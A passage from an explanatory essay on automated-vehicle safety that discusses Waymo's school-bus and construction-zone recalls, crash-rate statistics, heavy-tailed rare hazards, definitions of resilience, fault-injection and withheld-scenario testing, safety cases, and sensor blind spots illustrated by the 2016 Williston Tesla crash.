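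Before the update, the cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing. Waymo had not observed this behaviour before the update.

NHTSA opened an investigation after an incident involving a Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA, the car stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and installed a correction in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

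Reports of cars passing buses continued. By November, the Austin school district had listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had told it of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo may still have been installing the update when some of those later violations occurred. The installation period cannot explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026, which the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining. By late January, the district had documented 23 violations (Education Week, 2026).

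In November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency found that most of the incidents occurred after the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. If that is correct, later changes may have fixed what the first one did not. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, so a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a lack of violations.

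A school district also tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses, but the attempt failed, according to a March 2026 WIRED report that Koopman cites. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning is responsible, because once a model has learned a bad behaviour, engineers may struggle to find the training data that will change it. Waymo instead attributes the original failure to two parts of the software interacting badly after an update. Neither federal agency has established why the violations continued.

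Both recalls involve conflicts between safety measures that are reasonable on their own. In one, avoiding another freeway hazard took priority over staying out of a construction zone, and in the other, clearing the way for a bus took priority over waiting for its passengers. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of measures. For example, 100 measures form 4,950 pairs. Fixing one failure can therefore create another, a possibility that Koopman's two cases don't cover.

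Imperfect fixes limit reliability even without a heavy tail. In the earlier case with 100 types, if each fix prevents 90% of recurrences, the car still meets one surprise per 10 million miles after developers have fixed every type. More driving will reveal no new types, so further progress depends on better fixes.

### The crash record

Supporters of robotaxis can reply that all this matters little if the cars crash much less often than human drivers. There is substantial evidence that they do. Waymo compared over 270 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with benchmarks for human drivers. By its count, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer) and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer), regardless of fault.

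These figures imply about 58 serious crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 3 for Waymo. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Three observed crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to almost nine, and even nine would be about 85% below the human benchmark.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports filed with NHTSA (Waymo, 2025) and adjusted the benchmark to where its cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but that analysts see two limits in the data: the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and catastrophic crashes are rare.

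Independent work supports the direction of the result, though with a different measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. The institute's researchers cautioned that reporting rules differ for human and automated drivers, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

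More recent data support the same conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because Waymo had more cars on the road.

This record is a good reason to doubt that unknown hazards have made the service as a whole more dangerous than human driving. It is less informative about the hazards themselves, because automated cars do not get drunk or look at their phones, and avoiding those common human failures can lower the total even if the cars handle rare situations worse. An earlier edition of Waymo's comparison also used benchmarks for surface streets, so its results do not carry over to freeways, where passenger service began only in November 2025.

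Crash statistics also miss dangerous events that happen not to end in a crash. When Waymo announced the first freeway recall, NHTSA's data contained four incidents on or near freeways around Phoenix, none of them in a construction zone. Six cars had driven into construction zones there in April alone. The company reported no collisions in the 11 autumn incursions, but even if those incursions were independent, a sample that small is compatible with a collision rate of almost one in four.

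For deaths, the mileage is only just becoming informative. Suppose that an event occurs at a rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. This gives the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n miles, its rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 270 million miles without a death, the upper limit would be

3 / 270 million = 1.1 per 100 million miles.

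On US roads, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance could therefore barely show that it matched the human average. Showing half that rate would take about twice the distance. A single death would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.7. Koopman's test of a billion miles follows from similar reasoning. He assumes one critical mishap per 100 million miles and recommends testing for three to ten times that distance.

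These limits apply when the car and the roads it drives on stay the same. Waymo changes its software often and keeps adding cities, so its total miles come from many versions of the system. Combining those miles is reasonable if the system keeps improving, but the August 2025 release shows that an update can make a particular behaviour worse.

In Koopman's view, developers don't need to catch every edge case, only enough of them that people will accept the rest. He infers from robotaxi news that the industry has not reached that point. News coverage is a poor basis for this judgement because it reports strange failures but not the crashes that were avoided. Waymo's comparison is a better guide to the total risk so far, while the recalls are better evidence of whether repairs work.

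### Simulated rare cases

A developer who cannot drive 100 billion miles to encounter a rare event can try to simulate it. Software can place a mattress on a motorway ten thousand times in one night, with different lighting, traffic and speeds, without hurting anyone. Koopman acknowledged in a 2018 talk that simulation is cheaper than road testing and scales well, though developers have to trade cost against fidelity (how closely the simulation matches the world).

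Scenario generators are good at combining known factors, so simulation could add some of the 100,000 types in Koopman's second case to the developers' list even if no one has seen them on the road.

A generator is less useful for measuring what remains, because it produces events with the frequencies that its designers chose or that it learned from recorded data. Applying the Good–Turing estimate to its output would show how much of the generator's variety the tests had missed. An estimate of 0 would mean that the tests had covered everything the generator could produce, but any number of untested events could still occur on the road.

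Success in simulation also has to carry over to real traffic. During the freeway pause in mid-2026, Waymo used software upgrades, simulation and testing to improve its cars' behaviour around construction zones, but the cars still entered closed lanes in October. Waymo has not explained whether the simulations lacked the relevant situations or represented them inaccurately. The simulations may have caught many other failures before the cars returned. But this was a known hazard with recorded examples to copy, the easiest kind to simulate.

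### Families of surprises

A more serious objection is that one fix may cover several of the 100,000 types of surprise. For example, a car can treat a mattress, a ladder and a dead deer all as something solid in its lane. Koopman partly concedes this in his 2018 post, where he writes that generalising from observed data to classes of unusual situations will help.

Fixes that cover related types of surprise could have a large effect. Suppose the 100,000 types in the second case form 100 families of 1,000 types each. Each family then produces a surprise about once per 100 million miles, so testers see it about ten times in a billion miles. If one fix covers a whole family, the second case turns into the first and the ceiling disappears. If a fix covers only the variants that testers have seen, the rate stays at one surprise per 1.01 million miles. If it covers half of each family, the rate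 falls to one per 2 million miles.

How widely a fix applies therefore matters as much as how many surprises exist. Large models trained on images and text may recognise more members of a family than older software could, but their reliability has to be tested. One measure in Waymo's June update was aimed at a whole family and made the car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Such a measure works only if the car detects some sign of the family. The software may have failed for a different reason in each incursion in 2026, even though a driver would call them all the same mistake.

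Some families also need opposite responses. Stopping is usually right when an unknown object is ahead but wrong on a railway crossing, so a car has to identify the family before that family's general response can help.

### Measuring the tail

Developers could test the heavy-tail premise with data they already collect in some form. They would need to log every unsafe surprise, whether or not it led to a crash, with the software version, location and road type. They would also need to record the miles driven under each set of conditions. Requests for remote assistance would also help, though they miss failures that the car does not detect.

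The classification should be settled before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, a company could merge types to make the tail look light, or a critic could split them to make it look heavy. Two teams could classify the same events independently, and their disagreements would show how much the estimate depends on labels.

If the number of new failure types per million miles falls steadily under stable conditions, while old types keep recurring, the tail is light and finding and fixing failures can work. If new types still appear at almost the same rate after hundreds of millions of miles, Koopman is right that the tail is heavy. Counting recurrences after each repair would also show how often fixes prevent the same failure and whether they cover new failures in the same family.

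Analysts would also have to break the results down by possible harm. A log dominated by harmless oddities, such as cars hesitating in front of plastic bags, could have a very heavy tail but contain little danger. It is also possible that a few unseen types account for most of the potential deaths. Good–Turing estimates only the probability that the next surprise will be of a new type, so analysts would need separate estimates for the surprises that could have killed someone, based on far fewer sightings.

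## What resilience adds to robustness, and how to test for it

An automated car will meet some hazards before anyone has prepared a measure against them, however long the list of known failure sources grows. The outcome then depends on more general properties of the car and the company that runs it, which engineers describe with two overlapping terms, robustness and resilience. Robustness here means maintaining performance under a specified set of perturbations. A perturbation is any departure from the conditions the design assumed, whether in the car, its surroundings or other people's behaviour. Resilience means keeping harm low and recovering service under perturbations that nobody specified in advance.

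### Competing definitions

Published definitions differ on which perturbations count and what has to survive them. In its lecture slides, ReSIST, a European research network on dependable computing, called "resilient" a buzzword that computer engineers used mostly as a synonym for "fault-tolerant". It also quoted a 1985 book's definition of a robust system as one that keeps delivering service beyond its normal domain of operation, which is close to what many people now call resilience.

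In *Resilience*, Laprie (2007) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, robustness as dependability that persists despite external faults, and resilience as dependability that persists through functional, environmental or technological change. *How Resilient is your computer system?* gives a criterion that is easier to check, defining a system as resilient if its existing dependability mechanisms remain appropriate after a change. Waymo's August 2025 software release, which led some cars to drive past stopped school buses, failed that criterion.

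TIGARS, a British-Japanese project on the safety of automated vehicles, made a different distinction. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) separate two types of resilience using the design basis, the set of events that engineers have undertaken to make the system withstand. Type 1 resilience covers events inside the design basis and amounts to familiar qualities such as fault tolerance and robustness. Type 2 covers events beyond it, including threats that nobody knew about and threats that somebody knew about but dismissed as incredible, such as snow in a region where it almost never falls. They report that engineers often succeed with Type 1 and find Type 2 much harder.

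Mpidi Bita, Hovemann and Dumitrescu (2025) give the most recent definition of resilience written for cars in *Resilience-By-Design*. They found 70 entries for "resilience" in ISO's online database, selected nine and extracted the common elements. They define resilience as a system's ability to maintain its intended functionality and availability "despite unexpected disruptive events". The definition does not mention harm. A robotaxi that pulls over in thick smoke loses availability, while one that keeps driving at full speed stays available until it crashes.

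*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (Woods, 2015) sorts the technical uses of "resilience" into four. Suppose a robotaxi turns a corner and finds the street covered in firefighting foam, a situation the car's designers never considered. Rebound means that the car returns to normal driving once it has left the foam. Robustness means that it drives through the foam about as well as on a clean road. Graceful extensibility means that its usual way of driving no longer works, but it can still cope, for instance by slowing to walking pace, keeping larger gaps and getting a person's advice on how to leave. Sustained adaptability is the whole organisation's ability to keep adapting over years as the surprises change.

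The third use is the most relevant to a first encounter. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) contrasts resilience in this sense with brittleness, a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its boundaries. Every system has such boundaries because its resources are finite, and Woods holds that people usually think the boundaries are farther away than they are.

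### Fault tolerance, redundancy and adaptability

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, uses "resilience" to mean fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep operating after a fault or an error. It notes that the usual definition also covers changes outside the design envelope. The paper divides the situations a learned component may face into nested regions. In the innermost region, inputs match what the component was built for. In the next, inputs differ but the component still works, which is robustness. Further out, the component fails but the rest of the system prevents an accident, so a car can avoid a crash even when its perception model fails. Beyond that, the system fails too.

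Redundancy is one way to achieve fault tolerance. A system with two components doing the same job can detect when they disagree and switch to a safe state. With three, it can follow the majority and keep operating. If each component fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail together about three times in a million uses. But if some circumstance makes all three fail at once, and it occurs once in 10,000 uses, this shared failure is about 33 times as frequent, and adding more copies would not prevent it. Making the components dissimilar, for example by using different training data or types of model, should reduce shared failures, but Delseny and colleagues consider assessing the size of the reduction an open challenge.

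Adaptability means changing the response when conditions change. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systems that respond from systems that learn. A responsive car slows down whenever something obscures the road, and does the same next time. An adaptive car also learns from experience how windblown dust lengthens its braking distance.

Learning during a crisis is risky, however. Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, study mobile phone networks and conclude that a system based on statistical learning has to keep learning in operation to cope with unanticipated disruptions. They add that this involves experimenting with the changed surroundings, which leads to mistakes that can be irreversible or endanger lives. A car that experiments with an unfamiliar surface, for example, may slide into someone. A car therefore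 has to rely mainly on responses it already has when it first encounters a new situation, while the company learns from the encounter afterwards and updates the fleet.

### The resilience curve

Engineers often draw resilience as a curve of performance over time. In the version by Mpidi Bita and colleagues, performance starts at its normal level, a disturbance occurs, and the system detects it after some delay. Performance declines in the degradation phase until mitigation stops the decline. In the recovery phase, performance may return to its old level, stay below it, or rise above it if the system has learned something.

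In the foam example, the disturbance begins when the wheels touch the foam. Detection happens when the car senses that its wheels are slipping. It then slows down, which degrades service, and finds a clear place to stop, which is mitigation. Recovery begins when the car drives away, perhaps after someone has cleaned its sensors.

The phases do not always come in this order. In the foam, the car's ability to brake falls at once, before any software detects a problem. The software may also never detect one. Mpidi Bita and colleagues discuss a Tesla crash in which, by their account, the radar failed to detect a crossing lorry trailer and the camera did not interpret its white side as an obstacle. They argue that a resilient system should have recognised the changed operating conditions and acted. But neither sensor reported an obstacle, so the driving software had no obvious disagreement to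 react to. The later phases of the curve help only if the car detects a problem or was already driving with enough safety margin to cope with one.

### One curve for safety, another for service

A single number can summarise a service curve. Let Q(t) be the level of service at time t, from 0 for none to 1 for normal. Over a window of length T, the score is

S = (1/T) ∫ Q(t) dt,

which is the average level of service. In a one-hour window, a car that is safely parked throughout scores 0. One that runs at half service for 20 minutes and then fully scores (0.5 × 20 + 40)/60 = 0.83. Neither number reveals whether anyone was in danger. The parked car may have been the right response to a flooded street, and the other may have spent its 20 slow minutes among pedestrians it could not detect.

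A car therefore needs a second curve for safety, which could plot the risk of injury relative to normal driving. Suppose that a disturbance makes driving 100 times as risky until the car detects it and returns to normal risk. If detection takes five minutes, the average risk over an hour is (5 × 100 + 55)/60, or about 9 times normal. If it takes one minute, the average is about 2.7 times normal. These multipliers are illustrative, and real ones are hard to estimate for a disturbance that nobody has studied. The average can also be low despite a short, severe peak, so the safety curve's highest point needs a limit too.

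The safety curve has to include people outside the car. Koopman and Widen report that emergency responders in San Francisco recorded at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, which the fire department later raised to 74. None definitively harmed a person, but a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can delay a fire engine. Woods calls this pattern working at cross-purposes, where each part of a larger system acts sensibly for itself but the parts together make matters worse.

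Service also extends beyond the single car. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder may be safe by vehicle standards, while its user is stranded and other traffic has to avoid it. Someone has to send a replacement, recover the vehicle and tell those affected. The TIGARS team tested its method on an invented parcel service with driverless vehicles. They began with eight specifications and checked the service against each requirement in an international dependability standard, which led them to add more than 20 specifications. The result is evidence that designers overlook recovery when they first describe a service. It does not show whether the improved service would have recovered faster, because nobody ran the service and the hazard analysis was a preliminary brainstorming exercise.

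### The objection that resilience is empty

A sceptic can argue that resilience adds nothing to robustness. Every protective mechanism works only against some class of disturbances, and engineers who choose a mechanism thereby specify that class, at least roughly. Robustness is performance under a specified class of disturbances. So either no mechanism can provide resilience to unanticipated disturbances, or that resilience is just robustness.

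No design copes with everything. Even hard braking depends on the tyres touching the road and nobody following too closely. If a company claims resilience without naming any assumptions, nobody can check the claim.

The second step is weaker because "class of disturbance" can refer to causes or to effects. Glare, foil, mud and an unusual costume are different causes, but each can lead to a pedestrian missing from the car's model of the world. Engineers can specify that effect and prepare for it without having heard of the costume. The sceptic is right that they have specified something, but the hazard was not on their list.

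The last step depends on how "robust" is defined. Jensen and colleagues already count a car as robust if it continues to work in driving conditions that were unforeseen during its design, so by their definition the sceptic is right and little is lost. For effects that the designers specified, "robust to missing objects" is a fair description. The practical distinction is whether the protection depends on having identified the cause.

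Some resilience also comes from responses that nobody specified in advance. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a verb*, cites the mission control team for the American space shuttle, which developed its skill at handling anomalies while expecting that the next one would match none it had planned for or practised. The team had prepared a way to work out new responses. A robotaxi company's staff can also work out new responses if they have time, but it is much less clear that a car's software can do so in the half-second before a collision.

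The claim that one car is more resilient than another is also meaningful, because it can turn out to be false. Two cars can face the same hazard, new to both design teams, and one can hurt fewer people than the other.

### Designing against effects

The opening braking example, with a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, shows how one measure can cover many causes. The table compares two speeds when detection comes one second late and when grip is half the usual, without specifying the cause of either.

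| Effect | At 50 km/h | At 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops 7 m short | Stops 14 m short |
| Detection one second late | Hits at 33 km/h | Stops 3 m short |
| Half the grip | Hits at 27 km/h | Stops 4 m short |
| Both together | Hits at 42 km/h | Hits at 24 km/h |

Slowing by 10 km/h prevents the collision when either effect occurs alone, whether oil, wet leaves or foam caused the loss of grip. When both effects occur together, the car still hits the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed. Driving at 40 km/h instead of 50 also makes every trip take 25% longer, including those on which nothing goes wrong.

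Other measures against effects work similarly. Planning software can keep a path open in case its prediction of another driver is wrong, whatever the cause of the error. Bloomfield and colleagues derive a requirement for specific responses to expected faults and a default response to unexpected ones. They also describe an "eyes closed" strategy, in which a car whose sensors have all failed slows down and stops within space where it will stay clear of other vehicles. At 50 km/h, a gentle stop at 2 m/s² takes 7 seconds and 48 metres. The car must therefore establish, before it loses its sensors, that those 48 metres will stay free.

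The approach works best where the list of effects is short. Between perception and planning, an object can be missing, falsely detected, misplaced, mislabelled or late, or it can have the wrong speed. Combinations and timing make the list longer, and some effects can be unforeseen. In Koopman's example of a dog on a thin leash, a car could detect the dog and the person perfectly and still drive into the leash, because its model leaves out the connection between them. Cars that keep clear of anything odd might avoid the leash, but no one could have deduced this failure from a list of errors in object positions.

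### Tuned to the expected

Protection against one kind of disturbance can also increase the damage from another. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle showed this from 1999 onwards in models of what they called highly optimised tolerance. In one model, a designer places firebreaks in a forest to save as much timber as possible, given a forecast of where sparks will land. The best layouts lose little timber to the expected sparks, but they can lose a great deal if sparks land elsewhere or a firebreak has a flaw.

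A simplified version has a strip of forest 100 kilometres long with four firebreaks. If they are evenly spaced, any fire burns 20 kilometres. If every fire is forecast to start in the first 20 kilometres, the designer moves the breaks to kilometres 5, 10, 15 and 20. A fire in the forecast area then burns only 5 kilometres, but a fire anywhere else burns 80. The tuned layout loses less forest on average as long as fewer than one fire in five starts outside the forecast area.

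The trade-off arises here because the designer has only four breaks. Many measures in a car, though not all, also draw on a fixed stock. Software that brakes less readily for plastic bags may also brake less readily for an unfamiliar solid object. Giving priority to other freeway hazards may likewise have led Waymo's cars to enter closed lanes in May 2026. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in defences against deliberately manipulated images. Most were tailored to a known attack and offered little or no guarantee if the attacker changed strategy even slightly.

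Training a model to minimise its average loss produces a related bias. Matthiesen and colleagues prove that, for a given loss function, an event's contribution to the average shrinks to zero in proportion to its probability. Suppose a disruption has a probability of one in a billion and a loss a million times the ordinary average. It adds 0.001 to an average of 1, so learning to handle it would barely lower the average. The proof covers one event at a time. A heavy tail of 100,000 such events would contribute 100 times the ordinary loss in total, but the training data would still include few of them, if any.

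Matthiesen and colleagues acknowledge that large language models generalise to unfamiliar inputs better than this theory explains, and that such models might cope with many disruptions. The proof concerns what training rewards, but a model can acquire useful abilities that training didn't specifically reward, so tests are needed to find out whether it has them.

### Injecting errors between components

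In fault injection, engineers test how a design handles effects by creating those effects directly. They run the driving software in a simulator and alter the data passed between components. For example, they can imitate a missed pedestrian by deleting that person from the list that perception sends to planning. They then compare the result with the same run without the deletion, and record the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian, the speed of any impact, and how long the software took to detect the error and to recover.

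Testers can measure tolerance by varying the length of the deletion. In the braking example, a car can lose sight of the pedestrian for 0.5 seconds at 50 km/h, or 1.27 seconds at 40 km/h, and still stop in time. If perception sends ten updates a second, the car can miss 5 updates at the higher speed and 12 at the lower.

The result of a fault-injection test depends strongly on which errors are injected. In *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha and colleagues (2019) tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu with a tool that used machine learning to select the faults and situations most likely to compromise safety. The tool found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. Most random errors evidently did no harm, so a developer could inject millions of them and report a perfect score. The guided search reveals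 weaknesses but does not show how often they would matter on the road.

Injected errors should also last as long and occur together as often as real ones do. Fog can affect every camera for an hour, whereas a simulator that deletes objects independently from single frames produces errors more like flicker. End-to-end models have fewer interfaces between components where testers can inject errors. Testers can still alter the sensor data or the final commands, but they may be unable to remove only a pedestrian.

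Internet companies go further and practise on live systems. Woods reports that some accept small failures even during important periods of operation, because these reveal how well staff recognise anomalies, coordinate and stop a problem from spreading. A company should not block a driverless car's sensors in public traffic for this purpose, but it could rehearse its own response while real cars are on the road, for instance by simulating a sudden flood of requests for help or an order to clear a district.

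### Withholding whole families of disturbance

Fault injection tests effects that the testers chose, and if the designers know what those effects are, they will tune the car to them. An independent assessor could reduce this problem by withholding entire families of disturbance from the designers. For example, the designers might receive scenarios with fog, glare and fallen cargo, while the assessor withholds any with liquids on the road, animals or improvised barriers. The designers would freeze the software before the test starts.

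The test needs to withhold whole families rather than single variants, because a team that has trained its car on brown mattresses learns little from testing it with a blue one. If a car passes all 30 withheld families, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% for the share of such families that would defeat it. Testing more variants of the same families doesn't lower that limit. The 10% also assumes that the assessor drew the families at random from those the car will meet on the road, and nobody knows how to do that.

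As Jensen and colleagues note, a change in conditions can make a task harder for any system, even a perfect one. The assessor therefore needs a reference for comparison, such as another car or a careful human driver in the same simulator. The scoring should put harm first, but it should also count service, because otherwise a car could pass every scenario by stopping at the first odd reading.

Testing cars on withheld families of disturbances as well as listed ones can change which of two cars looks better. Suppose car A avoids harm in 99% of listed disturbances and 70% of withheld ones, while car B manages 97% and 90%. A conventional test on listed disturbances favours A. If more than about 9% of the disturbances on the road are unlisted, B avoids harm more often overall. The Good–Turing method could estimate the percentage of unlisted disturbances for a fleet driving under stable conditions.

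These tests cannot include a hazard that nobody has imagined, because the assessor has to know the withheld family even though the designers do not. Each family can be used only once, because the results reveal it to the developers. Jensen and colleagues mention SAIL-ON, a research programme with a related aim, in which the American defence research agency DARPA set out to develop principles for detecting, characterising and adapting to novelty. It is unclear whether any robotaxi company has allowed an outside body to run such a sealed test on its current software.

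### Warning indicators and the safety case

Warning signs recorded during driving can supplement tests before release. A useful indicator measures an effect whose cause may be unknown, such as how often the car first detects an object at less than its stopping distance. Another is the share of its room for manoeuvre that the car uses. In the braking example, the car needs 23 of the available 30 metres (77%) at 50 km/h, but only 53% at 40 km/h. Woods uses the term saturation for the point at which current demands have used up this capacity, and proposes the risk of saturation as the main thing to measure. A fleet that uses 90% of its room more and more often is becoming brittle, even if it has not crashed.

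UL 4600, a safety standard for automated vehicles, links such indicators to a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. As Koopman and Widen explain, the standard calls a vehicle safe if the risk left after mitigation is acceptable according to its safety case. It counts damage to property, the environment and animals as losses, alongside harm to people. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. This matters because a thousand hazards that each cause harm once in a billion hours together cause harm once in a million hours.

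A safety performance indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the case claims that cars enter closed lanes at most once per million freeway miles. In 2 million miles, the company should expect no more than two such entries on average. If the claim were true, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so six entries are a strong reason to withdraw the claim, even if nobody was hurt. The company has to fix the threshold in advance, because otherwise it could raise the threshold after seeing the count.

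Many safety cases still rely on a list of known problems. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) demonstrate such a method on a driverless regional train. They list known problems with learned components, break each into checkable requirements and gather evidence that the problem is absent. They advise adding new concerns as people discover them. The method gives an auditor specific requirements and evidence to inspect, but it provides no evidence about problems not yet on the list.

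According to Mpidi Bita and colleagues, German regulators require an applicant for approval of an autonomous vehicle to show that the vehicle can safely handle environmental conditions that may occur in its operating range but that tests cannot represent. A developer could support this claim with measured safety margins, fault-injection results and the record on withheld families, and attach an indicator to each assumption that could fail in service. UL 4600 leaves much of the judgement to whoever writes the safety case, including what "safe" means for that vehicle, so an outside assessor has to check the thresholds as well as the evidence.

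## Hazards the sensors do not register

A car can brake for an unfamiliar object or steer around it only if its planning software receives some information about the object. That information can be lost in four ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

### Four ways to miss a hazard

Some hazards produce no usable signal in any sensor. Black ice is thin and transparent, so a camera records the asphalt beneath it. A lidar pulse can pass through a glass door and measure the wall behind. A horizontal cable 1 cm thick can fall between lidar beams, which are about 10 cm apart at a distance of 30 metres if the angle between them is 0.2°. Holes are hard to detect because a car's sensors view the distant road almost horizontally. From a sensor 2 metres above the road, the line of sight drops only 4 cm as it crosses a 60 cm hole 30 metres away, so a hole 5 cm deep looks the same as one a metre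 deep.

Indirect evidence can help when sensors cannot detect a hazard directly. For example, temperatures near freezing, slight wheel slip and cars sliding on the road ahead all suggest ice.

Other hazards, such as a child behind a parked van, would be easy to detect if they weren't hidden or out of range. Better sensors are little help in the child's case, because the van blocks them too. The main remedy is to drive slowly enough to stop when the child appears.

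A hazard can also produce a signal that the software discards. Lidar detects echoes from raindrops, and radar detects echoes from manhole covers. The software has to filter these out to keep the car from braking unnecessarily, but the same filter can remove a real obstacle.

Finally, the software may register an object but treat it as harmless. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian whom the software labels as a waste bin. The planner then has the correct position but predicts that the object will not move. Novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, is one way to catch such errors.

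After a crash, investigators need the raw sensor data to tell whether a sensor received nothing or the software discarded its signal. A log that records only confirmed detections looks the same in both cases.

### The trailer at Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, and passed underneath it. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, a level 2 system that steers and keeps a following distance while the driver supervises, so the car did not have an automated driving system in the sense used here. People nevertheless often cite the crash as a case of software discarding sensor evidence.

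According to the official investigation, NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the truck turned left across the path of the car, which was travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a road with a 65 mph limit. The weather was clear, the sun was high behind the car, and a witness reported no problem with glare. Neither Autopilot nor the car's driver braked, although the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds, or 345 metres, to see each other and respond. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 108 metres to stop from 74 mph.

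The claim about discarded evidence comes from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who said, according to Good Morning America, that the radar tunes out things such as overhead road signs to avoid false braking. False braking is a real problem because a sign above the road is a large, stationary object straight ahead, and a radar that measures height poorly can confuse it with an obstacle on the road. A trailer crossing at right angles can produce a similar echo. It isn't moving along the road, so the radar measures the same closing speed as for a sign or a bridge.

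The NTSB did not establish that this happened. The car's data contained no sign that it had detected any vehicle or object at or just before the crash. Emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object it could not classify, but only if both the camera and the radar detected it. The agency concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. Mpidi Bita and colleagues say instead that the radar signal passed through the trailer, which would mean there was no usable echo to discard. The missing detection in the log is consistent with either a discarded echo or the lack of a usable one.

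Tesla said that Autopilot had not detected the trailer's white side against the bright sky. If the camera missed the trailer, the requirement that the camera and radar agree would have prevented braking even if the radar had detected it.

Crossing traffic was a known limitation of emergency braking at the time. NHTSA also investigated the crash, and the NTSB reports that none of the companies it contacted had designed their emergency braking for such collisions in models up to 2016. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to crossing vehicles. The supervising driver was supposed to respond instead. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by allowing the Tesla driver to disengage from driving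 for long periods. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes another fatal crash, in March 2019, in which a Tesla on Autopilot struck a semitrailer at Delray Beach, Florida.

### What a second sensor adds

Each type of sensor has its own limits, so a combination gives a more reliable picture, as Frischknecht-Gruber, Ricchiuto and colleagues (2023) note in *Ensuring Safety in Highly Automated Vehicles*. The improvement depends first on how the software combines the sensors' outputs. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 object in 1,000 and report a non-existent object in 1 of every 10,000 seconds. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

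If the car brakes when either sensor detects an object, it misses an object only when both sensors do, which happens once in a million objects. But it also brakes for every false report, about once every 83 minutes. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an object, it brakes falsely once in 100 million seconds, or about three years of continuous driving. It then misses 1 object in 500, twice as many as with a single sensor. The Tesla used this second rule for unclassified objects.

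The figure of one in a million also assumes that the sensors miss objects independently. If 1% of each sensor's misses have a cause that also blinds the other, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the two miss an object together once in 100,000 from this cause alone. Independent misses add just under one in a million, for a total of about 1 in 91,000. A third sensor with the same weakness would improve this only to about 1 in 100,000.

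Bad weather creates this dependence even when the sensors share no defect. Suppose that fog accounts for 1% of driving and that each sensor misses 1 object in 20 in fog and 1 in 2,000 otherwise. Each then misses about 1 object in 1,000 overall. Even if their errors are independent within each type of weather, both sensors miss about 1 object in 40,000, which is about 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. Almost all of these joint misses occur in fog.

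The physics of the sensors indicates which ones are likely to fail together:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | Distant objects lose contrast | Droplets scatter the pulses and return false echoes | Mostly unaffected |
| Heavy rain and spray | Drops blur the view | Water scatters the pulses | Somewhat weaker signal and more clutter |
| Low sun ahead | Part of the image saturates | Supplies its own light, though sunlight adds noise | Unaffected |
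| Mud or wet snow on the sensor | Blocked | Blocked | Weakened, sometimes blocked |

Camera and lidar compensate for each other's weaknesses poorly in fog but much better in low sun. Radar remains useful in fog, but its resolution may be too low to distinguish a pedestrian from the parked car beside them, so a car with all three sensors may effectively depend on one poor sensor in fog.

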